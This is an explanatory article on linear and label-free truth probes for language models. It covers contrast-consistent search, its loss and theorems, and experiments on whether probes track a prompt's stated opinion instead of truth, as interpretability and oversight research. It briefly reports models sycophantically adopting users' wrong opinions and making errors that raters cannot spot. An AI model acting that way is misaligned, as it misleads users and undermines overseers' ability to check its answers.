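# Label-free and supervised truth probes when a prompt contains a stated opinion

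## Truth probes and the problem of framing

A truth probe is a small classifier that predicts whether a sentence is true from the numbers a language model computes while processing the sentence. Researchers build these probes because a model can give wrong written answers even when it has learned the relevant facts in training. A model trained to imitate human text may repeat common misconceptions, and one trained to get high ratings may make errors that the raters cannot spot.

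Some truth probes learn from claims that people have labeled true or false. Others learn without labels, by comparing the model's activations when the same question is given opposite answers. Both kinds can do well on ordinary questions. But if the prompt also contains something conspicuous but irrelevant, such as a remark by the user that the claim is false, a probe may predict the remark instead of whether the claim is true. Researchers have been testing which kind is more reliable in these cases since 2022, and the answer depends a good deal on what the labels cover.

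### Activations and linear probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, usually a few thousand. This list is the activation at that layer and token, written in formulas as a vector x with d entries.

A probe needs one activation per claim, so its builder has to pick a token and a layer. The end of the sentence is a common choice of token, and Marks and Tegmark (2023) found evidence for it in *The Geometry of Truth*. They copied single activations from a prompt whose last statement was true into a prompt whose last statement was false. Copies taken at the end of the statement were among those that pushed the model's answer from "FALSE" toward "TRUE". *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that probe accuracy peaked in the middle layers for all its models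 and datasets.

A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds everything up:

score = θ·x + b = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ_d x_d + b

The weights θ define a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far along that direction x lies. The probe classifies claims with a score above zero as "true" and the rest as "false". Researchers usually convert the score to a probability with the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

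Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, warn that a successful probe shows only that the activations contain some signal correlated with the labels. The model may not use that signal, and the signal may not be the concept that the probe's builder had in mind. They therefore want probes tested on data that differ from the training data.

### Fitting a probe with and without labels

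A supervised probe starts from n claims with activations x₁ to xₙ and labels y₁ to yₙ, where 1 means true and 0 means false. Logistic regression looks for weights that give true claims probabilities near 1 and false claims probabilities near 0. It does so by minimizing

loss(θ, b) = −Σᵢ [ yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ) ], where pᵢ = σ(θ·xᵢ + b)

A true claim adds about 0.1 to this loss if the probe gives it a probability of 0.9 and about 2.3 if the probe gives it 0.1, so confident mistakes have the most influence on the weights.

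The other common method needs no optimization. It averages the activations of the true claims (μ⁺) and of the false claims (μ⁻) and takes the direction from one average to the other:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Marks and Tegmark first center the data, which lets them omit the bias term b. On the larger Llama 2 models, the mean-difference and logistic regression probes had similar accuracy. However, pushing activations along the mean-difference direction usually changed the model's own true-or-false answers more than pushing them along the logistic regression direction.

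Label-free probes depend on contrast pairs, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", an example from *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022). The fitting procedure gets the activations for both halves of every pair but no label for which half is true. Exactly one half is true, though, so anything in the activations that marks truth must take opposite values in the two halves. The paper's method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns this requirement into a quantity to minimize.

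Even a perfect label-free search for a truth direction does not determine which end of the direction means "true". Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, decide this by checking the probe on labeled examples and reversing it if it does worse than chance. Label-free probes in these experiments therefore tend to use one bit of information from the labels.

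### What framing does to a prompt

Take a true claim and write it in three ways:

- The city of Toronto is in Canada.
- The city of Toronto is in Canada. I think this is false.
- The city of Toronto is in Canada. An expert in geography said this is false.

The claim that Toronto is in Canada is true in all three prompts. The added sentence is a framing feature, a part of the prompt that doesn't affect whether the claim is true. But the activation at the end of the prompt depends on all the text before it, so the three prompts produce three different activations for the same claim. Contrast pairs do not cancel this difference. When one half of a pair ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", only one half agrees with the stated opinion, so agreement with the opinion differs between the halves just as truth does.

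Asking a model directly, without examining its activations, is a less reliable way to check facts when the user states a wrong opinion. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) found that such opinions lowered the accuracy of all 14 models tested. This effect may arise late in the computation. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that, in one Llama model, the preference for the user's answer pulled ahead only in the mid-to-late layers, around layers 16 to 19. A probe might therefore recover the truth from the activations even when the model's answer is wrong. This is unproven, since the same experiment found that a strong preference for the correct answer never formed once the opinion was in the prompt.

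### Measuring resistance to framing

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) tested this concern in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. Their prompts ask whether a movie review is positive or negative, and each includes the opinion of a character, Alice. A random half of the prompts state that Alice thinks the review is positive, and the other half that she thinks it is negative, regardless of the review's actual sentiment. They score each probe on accuracy against truth, which is the share of its outputs that match the correct label, and accuracy against the framing, which is the share that match Alice's stated opinion. A probe resists framing if its accuracy against truth stays about the same as on prompts without an opinion and its accuracy against the framing stays near 50 percent.

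The table applies this to eight claims and two invented probes. Half the true claims and half the false ones come with the opinion "true". The numbers in parentheses are the probes' scores.

| Claim | Correct label | Opinion in prompt | Probe that tracks truth | Probe that tracks the opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto is in Canada | true | true | true (+1) | true (+3) |
| Cats are mammals | true | true | true (+1) | true (+3) |
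| Seventy-four is larger than sixty-one | true | false | true (+1) | false (−1) |
| The Spanish word "carne" means "meat" | true | false | true (+1) | false (−1) |
| Denver is in Vietnam | false | true | false (−1) | true (+1) |
| Hanoi is in Poland | false | true | false (−1) | true (+1) |
| The Spanish word "fruta" means "goat" | false | false | false (−1) | false (−3) |
| Chicago is in Canada | false | false | false (−1) | false (−3) |
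| **Accuracy against truth** | | | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| **Accuracy against the framing** | | | 4 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

It matters that the opinions are independent of the truth. If they had been right for six of the eight claims, the second probe would have scored 75 percent against truth and might have been mistaken for a mediocre truth probe. Independence also limits the sum of the two accuracies. Opinion and label agree on half the claims, where an output matches both or neither, and disagree on the other half, where it matches exactly one. The two accuracies therefore add up to at most 150 percent, so a probe that scores 90 percent against the framing can score at most 60 percent against truth.

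An expert's opinion is ordinarily evidence, so a probe that follows it does not seem to be making a mistake when the model has no other evidence about the claim. The test is therefore fair only on claims whose truth is encoded in the activations independently of the opinion, and the experimenters have to show that separately.

### AUROC, the floor and the ceiling

A probe's accuracy depends on the cutoff between "true" and "false". Many experiments instead use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which needs no cutoff. It is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true claim higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Below 0.5, the probe tends to score false claims higher than true ones.

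The two measures can disagree. In the table, the probe that tracks the opinion gives the true claims scores of 3, 3, −1 and −1, and the false claims 1, 1, −3 and −3. It ranks 12 of the 16 possible pairs of a true and a false claim correctly, for an AUROC of 0.75. That is a respectable score, even though the probe's yes-or-no outputs always follow the opinion. Mallen and colleagues study models that give correct answers in one character's name and wrong answers in another's. In one of their main comparisons, they avoid the problem by computing AUROC only on examples where the two characters disagree. On the four rows of the table where label and opinion disagree, AUROC drops to 0 for the probe that tracks the opinion and stays at 1 for the probe that tracks truth.

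Researchers also compare a probe's score with a baseline from random probes, whose weights are randomly generated rather than learned from data. This baseline is above 50 percent more often than one might expect, because researchers also use labeled examples to choose each random probe's sign, and reversing every probe that does worse than chance raises the average. Mallen and colleagues computed AUROCs for ten million random probes and concluded that directions that separate true from false reasonably well are fairly common. A label-free probe that scores 70 percent may therefore have learned very little.

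The ceiling is a supervised probe trained with correct labels on the same kind of prompts as the test. If it scores high, the activations encode the truth in a form that a linear probe can use, which also answers the objection about expert opinions. Burns and colleagues evaluate their ceiling on held-out questions, whereas Farquhar and colleagues report accuracy on the training examples. Training accuracy can overstate the ceiling, since a probe with thousands of weights can fit a modest number of examples partly by memorizing them.

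### Two supervised probes that behave differently

Researchers train supervised probes on two kinds of labeled data. Some use framed prompts, which contain the same sort of opinion as the test prompts. Others use bare factual claims, then apply the probe to prompts that contain opinions.

A made-up model with two numbers in each activation shows why the difference matters. Suppose truth adds 1 to the first number and falsehood subtracts 1, while a stated opinion adds 2 to both numbers if it is "true" and subtracts 2 from both if it is "false". A true claim with the opinion "false" then has the activation (1 − 2, 0 − 2), or (−1, −2).

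On plain facts, every true claim is at (1, 0) and every false claim is at (−1, 0), so logistic regression and the mean difference both put all the weight on the first coordinate. On the eight framed claims, the resulting probe gives scores of 3, −1, 1 and −3, the same as those in the table's last column. Although the probe learned a direction that separates true from false plain facts, its scores on the framed claims follow the stated opinion.

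Logistic regression on the framed prompts does better. The second number encodes only the opinion, so the fitted weights subtract it from the first. The score x₁ − x₂ is then +1 for every true claim and −1 for every false one, which matches the probe that tracks truth. Marks and Tegmark describe this tilt as a weakness of logistic regression, because they want the direction along which the model represents truth and the tilted weights point in a different direction. For resisting framing, however, the tilt is the only benefit of the labels. The plain mean difference lacks it because the opinions average out. Its direction is again (1, 0) up to scale, so the probe follows the opinion even though it was trained on framed prompts. Marks and Tegmark correct the mean difference by multiplying it by the inverse of the covariance within each class, but only when the test data resemble the training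 data.

A probe trained on plain facts need not fail, either. If the opinion added 0.5 instead of 2, all eight of the probe's scores would have the right sign. Whether it fails depends on how far an opinion moves the activation along the direction learned from plain facts, compared with how far truth moves it, and only experiments on real models can settle that. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) gives some reason for caution, as it reports that just adding instructions to judge correctness changes the direction a probe learns and affects how well the probe carries over to other tasks.

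*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests two supervised probes on the same math problems. Each problem comes with two solutions and a sentence reporting a professor's answer, which matches one of the two at random. One probe, used as the ceiling, is trained with correct labels on prompts of this kind. The other is trained only on number comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". Anyone can label number comparisons, but a person checking hard claims may not have correct labels for problems like these.

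The second probe is tested on a new task and on prompts that include an opinion. Separating the effects of these two changes requires testing it on the same math problems without the professor, which Canavan and colleagues also do. Label-free probes, by contrast, are trained on the problems with the professor's opinion included, but without any indication of whether the professor is right.

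## The 2022 experiment that introduced contrast-consistent search

Burns and colleagues designed contrast-consistent search for questions whose answers people may not be able to check. In their 2022 paper, they also tested the method on prompts designed to mislead the language model. The results were the first evidence that a label-free probe can stay accurate when the prompt's framing is misleading.

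### Contrast pairs and normalization

A contrast pair can use answers other than "Yes" and "No". For example, both halves might contain the question of whether the movie review "I loved this movie" is positive or negative, with the answer "positive" in one half and "negative" in the other. Burns and colleagues run the language model on each half and keep the activation at the last token, usually from the last layer. This gives two activations, x⁺ and x⁻.

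These activations differ in two ways. They come from prompts that end in different words, and one of the prompts is true while the other is false. The words are a problem, because a probe that outputs 1 after "positive" and 0 after "negative" is perfectly consistent and knows nothing about the review. Burns and colleagues therefore subtract the average of each half separately before fitting the probe:

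x̃⁺ = x⁺ − μ⁺ and x̃⁻ = x⁻ − μ⁻

Here μ⁺ is the average activation over all prompts that end in the first answer, and μ⁻ is the average over all prompts that end in the second. (They also rescale each half, but this matters less.)

Suppose one number in the activation gets +5 from the word "positive" and −5 from "negative", plus 1 if the prompt is true and minus 1 if it is false. With two positive reviews and two negative ones, the "positive" prompts have the values 6, 6, 4 and 4, and the "negative" prompts have −6, −6, −4 and −4. The averages are 5 and −5. Subtracting each group's average from its values leaves 1, 1, −1, −1 and −1, −1, 1, 1, which depend only on whether the prompt is true.

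This works because half of the reviews are positive. If all four were positive, every "positive" prompt would have the value 6, the average would also be 6, and the subtraction would remove the information about truth along with the effect of the word. Angsten and Hays (2023), in *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, point out that Burns and colleagues balanced all their datasets, which requires labels. When Angsten and Hays unbalanced the movie reviews, performance dropped considerably once the split reached about 20 to 80. On another dataset, it dropped considerably only at 10 to 90.

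Normalization can also fail to remove information about a statement's wording. Levinstein and Herrmann applied CCS to Meta's LLaMA 30b in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). They used simple statements and their negations, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The probes reached a low loss but were no more accurate than chance. They had learned which half of each pair contained the negation, even though the halves had been normalized separately.

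### The consistency and confidence terms

The probe converts each normalized activation into a probability of being true, p = σ(θ·x̃ + b), with the same logistic function that supervised probes use. This gives two probabilities per pair, p⁺ and p⁻. The loss for a pair has two terms:

consistency = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence = [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The CCS loss is the sum of a consistency term and a confidence term, averaged over all pairs. The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities in a pair add up to 1. The confidence term is zero when at least one of them is 0.

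If a probe assigns a pair p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the probabilities sum to 1.1 instead of 1, so the consistency term is 0.1² = 0.01. The confidence term is the square of the smaller probability, 0.2² = 0.04. Adding the two terms gives a loss of 0.05. The table compares this pair with others.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
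| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Both terms are needed because a probe trained with only the consistency term could reach zero loss by outputting 0.5 for every input, and one trained with only the confidence term could do so by outputting 0 for every input.

Burns and colleagues train ten probes by gradient descent, each starting from different random weights and going through the data 1,000 times. They keep the probe with the lowest loss.

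### From two probabilities to one answer

Since p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ are two estimates of the same thing, the method averages them:

p̃ = ½[p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)]

For the pair with 0.9 and 0.2, the average is ½(0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85, so the prediction is the first answer. A pair with 0.2 and 0.9 has the same loss but an average of 0.15, so the prediction is the second answer. The loss therefore can't be used to tell which prediction is right.

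Burns and colleagues decide which side of the probe means "true" by computing accuracy on the test set both ways and reporting the higher number, so CCS can't score below 50 percent in their results. They also suggest a way to decide without labels. If the probe puts "Cats are mammals" and "Denver is in Vietnam" on opposite sides, one of the claims must be false. The sentence "Cats are mammals and Denver is in Vietnam" is then false too, and the side it lands on is the "false" side. This depends on the model's activations handling "and" correctly. Burns and colleagues did not try it, but Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang used this kind of logic to remove the need for labels in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* (2023).

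The averaging also hides much inconsistency. Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, found that the loss on questions the probe had not seen in training was sometimes above 0.2, the loss a probe would get by answering 0.4 to everything. The probes often rated both halves of a pair as true, or both as false. Their answers were still mostly correct because the probes tended to be more confident on the half they got right. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a probe has the logical consistency that motivated the method.

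### The top-component method

The paper includes a simpler method that doesn't use this loss. For each pair, it computes the difference x̃⁺ − x̃⁻, which cancels out anything that affects both halves equally, such as the name of the movie. In the example with four reviews, the differences are 2, 2, −2 and −2. The method then finds the direction along which the differences vary most (the top principal component) and classifies each pair by whether its difference falls above or below zero along that direction. The direction's sign is again arbitrary.

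It may seem odd that the direction of greatest variance should have anything to do with truth. The research group EleutherAI explained the connection in 2024 using a standard identity. If s⁺ and s⁻ are the positions of the two halves along some direction, then

Var(s⁺ − s⁻) = Var(s⁺) + Var(s⁻) − 2 Cov(s⁺, s⁻)

The first two terms are large when the positions are spread out, which corresponds roughly to confidence. The covariance term adds to the total when a high value on one half goes with a low value on the other, which corresponds to consistency. The top-component method therefore selects for much the same properties as CCS, but in a single calculation with no random starting point.

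Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, found that CCS also relies heavily on variance. They trained probes on Llama 2 7B with one of the two loss terms removed, using five datasets on which ordinary CCS scored 87 to 100 percent. The probes still averaged 81 to 100 percent with only the confidence term, but 60 to 70 percent with only the consistency term. The consistency term alone still did badly when Schouten and Bloem used other means to block the trivial solution of answering 0.5 to everything, so the confidence term must do more than prevent that solution. They showed that it also pulls the probe toward directions of high variance. Both label-free methods thus favor prominent features, and truth isn't always the most prominent difference between the two halves.

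This can go wrong even when nobody has added anything to the prompt, as one of their datasets, COPA, shows. The task in COPA is to choose which of two events is the more likely cause or effect of a third. Schouten and Bloem applied their own related method to it and found that the leading direction corresponded to whether the chosen event was pleasant or unpleasant. The second direction predicted the correct answer 70 percent of the time.

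The two methods can also differ in accuracy. When Schouten and Bloem took activations at the answer word, the top-component method matched CCS on most datasets. When they took them at the period after the answer, it scored only 51 to 56 percent on three datasets where CCS typically scored 92 to 98. The activations at the period still encoded truth, but in the second or fourth component rather than the top one.

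### Accuracy on ordinary questions

Burns and colleagues tested six language models on ten datasets. The questions covered the sentiment of reviews, the topics of news stories, whether one sentence implies another, the endings of short stories, and physical common sense, among other things. Each dataset had 1,000 questions, except COPA, which had 500. They used 60 percent of the questions for fitting and 40 percent for testing, and phrased each dataset's questions in 8 to 13 ways.

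The researchers compared the probes with each model's zero-shot answer, the one to which it assigns the higher probability. Models often favor one answer regardless of the question, so the researchers shifted the cutoff until each answer was chosen half the time. This calibration raised average zero-shot accuracy from 62.8 to 67.2 percent. As a supervised ceiling, they trained logistic regression on the same normalized pairs with correct labels. The table gives accuracy in percent and omits the sixth model, T0, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets.

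| Method | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, calibrated | 64.3 | 76.3 | 56.0 | 58.8 | 80.4 | 67.2 |
| CCS | 62.1 | 78.5 | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 71.2 |
| Top-component method | 65.7 | 77.0 | 60.8 | 68.3 | 78.8 | 70.1 |
| Supervised ceiling | 79.8 | 86.1 | 78.1 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 83.7 |

CCS beat the models' own answers by 4 points on average, and its accuracy varied about half as much with the phrasing of the question. It was still 12.5 points below the ceiling, so the activations contained a lot of information about the answers that CCS missed. CCS was weakest on GPT-J, the only model in the table built purely to predict the next token, as most later chat models are.

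The top-component method reached about 98 percent of CCS's average accuracy, or 95 percent of its margin over chance. Most of the performance therefore comes from the contrast pairs and the normalization, and the new loss adds about one percentage point. Burns and colleagues were more optimistic, concluding from the same numbers that truth is a prominent feature and therefore easy to find. Their other evidence was that CCS sometimes did well with a single contrast pair, and that probes fitted on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8 percent across datasets, which is hard to explain if the probes had just learned a quirk of those reviews.

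Roger thought readers had often gotten "a bit carried away" with these results. On some easy datasets, probes with random, untrained weights averaged 75 percent accuracy. Roger also fitted CCS 20 times, each time requiring the new direction to be orthogonal to all the earlier ones. Average accuracy dropped only slightly, so CCS does not identify a unique truth direction. Burns replied that they had never claimed to find a unique direction, and that going from 75 to 95 percent accuracy, as CCS seemed to do in some of Roger's tests, cuts errors by a factor of five.

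EleutherAI later wrote that the effectiveness of CCS varied widely across runs, datasets and models. The EleutherAI team tried to build a more robust successor by also requiring paraphrases of a claim to get similar scores, but found no convincing improvement.

### The misleading prefix

A language model given false text may predict that more false text will follow. Burns and colleagues used this idea to test whether CCS still works when a model's own answers become unreliable. They put seven questions with absurd answers before each prompt. In these answers, human life expectancy in the United States is 10 years, the square root of banana is 42, and the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. The table shows accuracy in percent with and without this prefix.

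| Method | UnifiedQA, no prefix | UnifiedQA, prefix | Mean of five models, no prefix | Mean of five models, prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, calibrated | 80.4 | 70.9 | 67.2 | 65.4 |
| CCS | 82.1 | 83.8 | 71.2 | 71.2 |
| Top-component method | 78.8 | 76.7 | 70.1 | 70.0 |
| Supervised ceiling | 89.8 | 90.1 | 83.7 | 84.3 |

With the misleading prefix, the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell by 9.5 points, while that of CCS rose slightly. This result is the basis for the paper's claim that CCS is robust to misleading prompts, but the evidence comes mostly from this one model. The prefix had little effect on the answers of most other models, and it raised GPT-J's zero-shot accuracy from 56.0 to 59.2 percent. On DeBERTa, CCS fell from 78.5 to 75.4 percent, a larger drop than in DeBERTa's own answers.

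It is also unclear whether the prefix misled UnifiedQA. Burns and colleagues found that a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, and they acknowledge that the model may have done worse simply because the prompts looked unusual. They did find some evidence of imitation. On movie reviews, the prefix made words unrelated to sentiment, including many numbers, more likely, and several of the absurd answers contain numbers. But a model that starts answering sentiment questions with numbers seems confused about the task, which is different from believing or repeating a falsehood about the review.

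The result also depends on which part of the model the probe reads. UnifiedQA has an encoder, which processes the prompt, and a decoder, which produces the answer. The CCS figures in the table come from the encoder. When CCS was applied to the decoder's activations, the prefix lowered its accuracy from 81.0 to 73.5 percent, almost as large a drop as in the model's own answers.

### Constant and varying framing

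The prefix was the same for every question, which makes this a much easier test than one with a user's opinion. In the simplest case, the prefix shifts every activation by the same vector c. The averages then shift by c as well, and normalization removes it completely:

(x⁺ + c) − (μ⁺ + c) = x⁺ − μ⁺

In the ideal case, the probe gets exactly the same inputs as it would without the prefix. In real models, however, adding a constant text can change how strongly the activations encode truth. Roger found that adding "That's right!" after every answer in GPT-J made CCS much less accurate on the last layer. Logistic regression with labels was unaffected, so the activations still encoded truth in a form that a supervised probe could find. CCS was less affected by such additions eight layers earlier.

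Even so, a probe can't track a constant text in place of truth. The text about the moon Olympics appears before both positive and negative reviews, so it can't be why a probe answers "positive" to one review and "negative" to another. There is also no way to measure how often the probe's answers match the framing, because the framing doesn't favor different answers on different questions.

When a stated opinion varies at random from review to review, agreement with it stays in the activations alongside truth, even after normalization. We can score each prompt +1 if its final answer agrees with the opinion and −1 if it disagrees. Half the prompts ending in "positive" score +1 and half score −1, so their average is zero and normalization removes nothing. The same is true of the prompts ending in "negative". Farquhar and colleagues later proved that the CCS loss doesn't distinguish such a feature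 from truth, and their experiments with Alice's opinions tested whether probes track agreement with them in practice.

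## Why consistency does not single out truth

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) assumes that few features other than truth take opposite values in the two halves of a contrast pair. If so, a search for confident and consistent answers should find truth, or at least a short list of candidates. But Farquhar and colleagues proved two theorems showing that the CCS loss does not narrow down the candidates.

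### Any yes-or-no feature can have zero loss

Let h be any rule that assigns 1 or 0 to each question q. It could be the correct answer, Alice's opinion or the result of a coin toss. The first theorem is that some probe has zero CCS loss and answers every question according to h. That probe is

p⁺ = h(q) and p⁻ = 1 − h(q)

The proof consists of putting these values into the two loss terms:

consistency = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0

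confidence = [min(h, 1 − h)]² = 0

The second line holds because h is either 0 or 1, so either h or 1 − h is zero. The probe's final answer is the average ½[h + (1 − (1 − h))], which equals h.

The table compares truth with Alice's opinion on four questions, with 1 for yes and 0 for no.

| Question | Correct answer | Alice's opinion | Truth probe (p⁺, p⁻) | Alice probe (p⁺, p⁻) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
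| Are cats mammals? | 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Is Denver in Vietnam? | 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Is Toronto in Canada? | 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Is Hanoi in Poland? | 0 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

Both probes have zero loss on all four questions, although their answers differ on two of them. There are 16 ways to answer four yes-or-no questions, and each set of answers has its own zero-loss probe. For 1,000 questions, there are 2^1000 ways, a number with 302 digits.

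Supervised training also leaves many candidate probes, but the problem is milder. A probe with zero supervised loss agrees with the labels on all the training questions, so it can only be wrong on other questions, while a probe with zero CCS loss can be wrong on half of the training questions.

### Any probe can become any classifier

The second theorem covers real probes, which never output exactly 0 or 1 because the logistic function only approaches those values. For any probe p, whatever its loss, and any rule g for answering the questions, there is a new probe that answers every question according to g and has the same loss as p. The new probe keeps both of p's probabilities where p's answer already matches g, and replaces each probability with 1 minus itself where it doesn't.

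The flip leaves the consistency term unchanged, because [p⁺ + p⁻ − 1]² becomes [(1 − p⁺) + (1 − p⁻) − 1]² = [1 − p⁺ − p⁻]², which is the same number. The flip also turns the average prediction p̃ into 1 − p̃, so the answer reverses.

The confidence term is less cooperative. In the original loss it is [min(p⁺, p⁻)]², which rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1. Farquhar and colleagues therefore use a symmetrized version, both in the theorem and in their experiments:

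symmetrized confidence = [min(p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻)]²

The flip only reorders the four numbers in the parentheses, so their minimum stays the same. The table shows the difference for a pair with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2.

| Pair | p⁺ | p⁻ | Average prediction | Original loss | Symmetrized loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Flipped | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
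| Swapped | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Under the original loss, the flip lowers the confidence term from 0.04 to 0.01, so the two probes no longer have equal loss. Farquhar and colleagues regard this asymmetry as a quirk of the formula, since there is no reason to prefer low probabilities. The asymmetry also makes 0.4 the best constant output under the original loss. Under the symmetrized loss, 0.4 and 0.6 are equally good.

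The conclusion doesn't really depend on this correction. Swapping the two probabilities, as in the last row, also reverses the answer, and it leaves even the original loss unchanged because neither term depends on which probability belongs to which half.

### What the theorems leave open

In both theorems, the probe's outputs are chosen separately for each question. A linear probe must use the same weights for every question, so it may be unable to produce those outputs. Even if it can, training may lead to a different probe. Farquhar and colleagues state that they prove neither that a linear probe can express these solutions nor that training finds them.

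Requiring a probe to be linear constrains it little when there are few training questions. An activation in GPT-J has 4,096 entries, and Burns and colleagues fitted most of their probes on 600 questions, or 1,200 activations. A linear probe with more weights than training activations can generally memorize almost any pattern of answers to the training questions. Memorization doesn't help with new questions, which is consistent with the finding in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* that CCS probes often overfitted and had a high loss on questions outside the training set.

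Coin-toss answers are therefore not a serious alternative to truth if researchers test the probe on new questions. However, in a reply to Roger, Burns argued that a label-free method does not need this test, because researchers can always include the questions they care about in the training data. Training on those questions is convenient, but researchers then lose the test's protection against memorized patterns.

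The more serious alternatives to truth are features that the language model itself encodes, because a probe that reads one of them keeps its low loss on new questions. The prompt, the model and the optimizer may affect which feature training finds. Farquhar and colleagues know of no robust argument that any of these favors truth.

### How an opinion passes the consistency test

CCS can learn Alice's opinion instead of the truth, but not by reading it directly. The prompt states her opinion before the final answer, so it is the same in both halves of the pair. A probe that reads it directly outputs 1 for both halves when Alice says yes and 0 for both when she says no. Either way, the consistency term is 1, the worst possible value.

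Let a be +1 in the half that ends in "Yes" and −1 in the half that ends in "No". Let t be +1 if the correct answer to the question is yes and −1 if it is no, and let o be +1 if Alice's opinion is yes and −1 if it is no. A half is true when a·t = +1, and it agrees with Alice when a·o = +1. Switching halves changes the sign of a but not of t or o. The table gives the value in the "Yes" half first.

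| Question | t | o | Truth of each half (a·t) | Agreement with Alice (a·o) | Opinion alone (o) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | +1 | +1 | +1, −1 | +1, −1 | +1, +1 |
| Is Denver in Vietnam? | −1 | +1 | −1, +1 | +1, −1 | +1, +1 |
| Is Toronto in Canada? | +1 | −1 | +1, −1 | −1, +1 | −1, −1 |
| Is Hanoi in Poland? | −1 | −1 | −1, +1 | −1, +1 | −1, −1 |

The opinion itself fails the test, but agreement with the opinion passes because it flips between the halves, as truth does. A probe that outputs 1 for agreement and 0 for disagreement is the Alice probe from the first table. Averaging its two outputs gives Alice's opinion, since she said yes if the "Yes" half agrees with her.

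Agreement also survives normalization even if the opinions are not evenly split, as long as they are not all the same. If Alice said yes to 80 percent of the questions, the average of a·o in the "Yes" half would be 0.6. Subtracting it would leave 0.4 where she said yes and −1.6 where she said no, which are still easy to tell apart.

More normalization can't easily fix this, because a·t and a·o both multiply the answer word by a property of the question. A commenter on Marks's *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* (2024) points out that truth itself is an XOR in a contrast pair. XOR (exclusive or) checks whether two yes-or-no values differ. A fix therefore has to remove the XOR represented by a·o while keeping the one represented by a·t.

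A linear probe can follow agreement between a and o only if the language model has already computed it and encodes it along a separate direction, because no weighted sum of a and o is positive when they match and negative when they differ. When the prompt states an opinion, the model may be able to compute agreement just by checking for a repeated word. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their probe may detect whether the "positive" or "negative" in Alice's sentence is the same word as the one at the end of the prompt. In that case, the probe does not depend on any representation of what Alice believes.

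Schouten and Bloem found products of this kind using plain statements. They wrote claims about which country a city is in, each in four versions, with the right or wrong country and with or without a negation. Whether the full sentence is true depends on the product of these two choices. In Llama 2, one direction separated true sentences from false ones, a second separated them by whether the claim was true before any negation, and a third separated negated sentences from the rest. The model thus encoded both factors and their product. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) cites Marks for evidence that models also do this with two unrelated features, which is a less obvious case.

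### Why the more prominent feature wins

If truth and agreement both pass the test, something other than consistency has to decide between them. A simplified version of a derivation by Laurito and colleagues shows what it is. Suppose the activation for one half of a pair is

x = a·w + o·v + (a·t)·r + (a·o)·s + c

where w, v, r and s are vectors that encode the answer word, the opinion, truth and agreement, and c is everything else that the two halves share. Subtracting one half from the other gives

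x⁺ − x⁻ = 2w + 2t·r + 2o·s

The opinion itself cancels out, however strongly the model encodes it. Normalization then removes 2w, which leaves only truth and agreement. (Laurito and colleagues include a further term, for cases where the distracting feature changes how the model encodes truth.)

They then look at how much the differences vary along a given direction. If X and Y are the positions of the two normalized halves along it, and E means the average over all questions, then

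Var(X − Y) = E(X²) + E(Y²) − 2E(XY)

EleutherAI used this identity to explain the top-component method. It is simpler here because normalization makes the averages of X and Y zero. The squares again correspond to confidence and the last term to consistency. The table shows the results for perpendicular vectors of length 1 for truth, 2 for agreement and 3 for the opinion.

| Feature | "Yes" half, X | "No" half, Y | E(X²) + E(Y²) | −2E(XY) | Variance of the difference |
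|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth of the half | t | −t | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Agreement with the opinion | 2o | −2o | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| The opinion itself | 3o | 3o | 18 | −18 | 0 |

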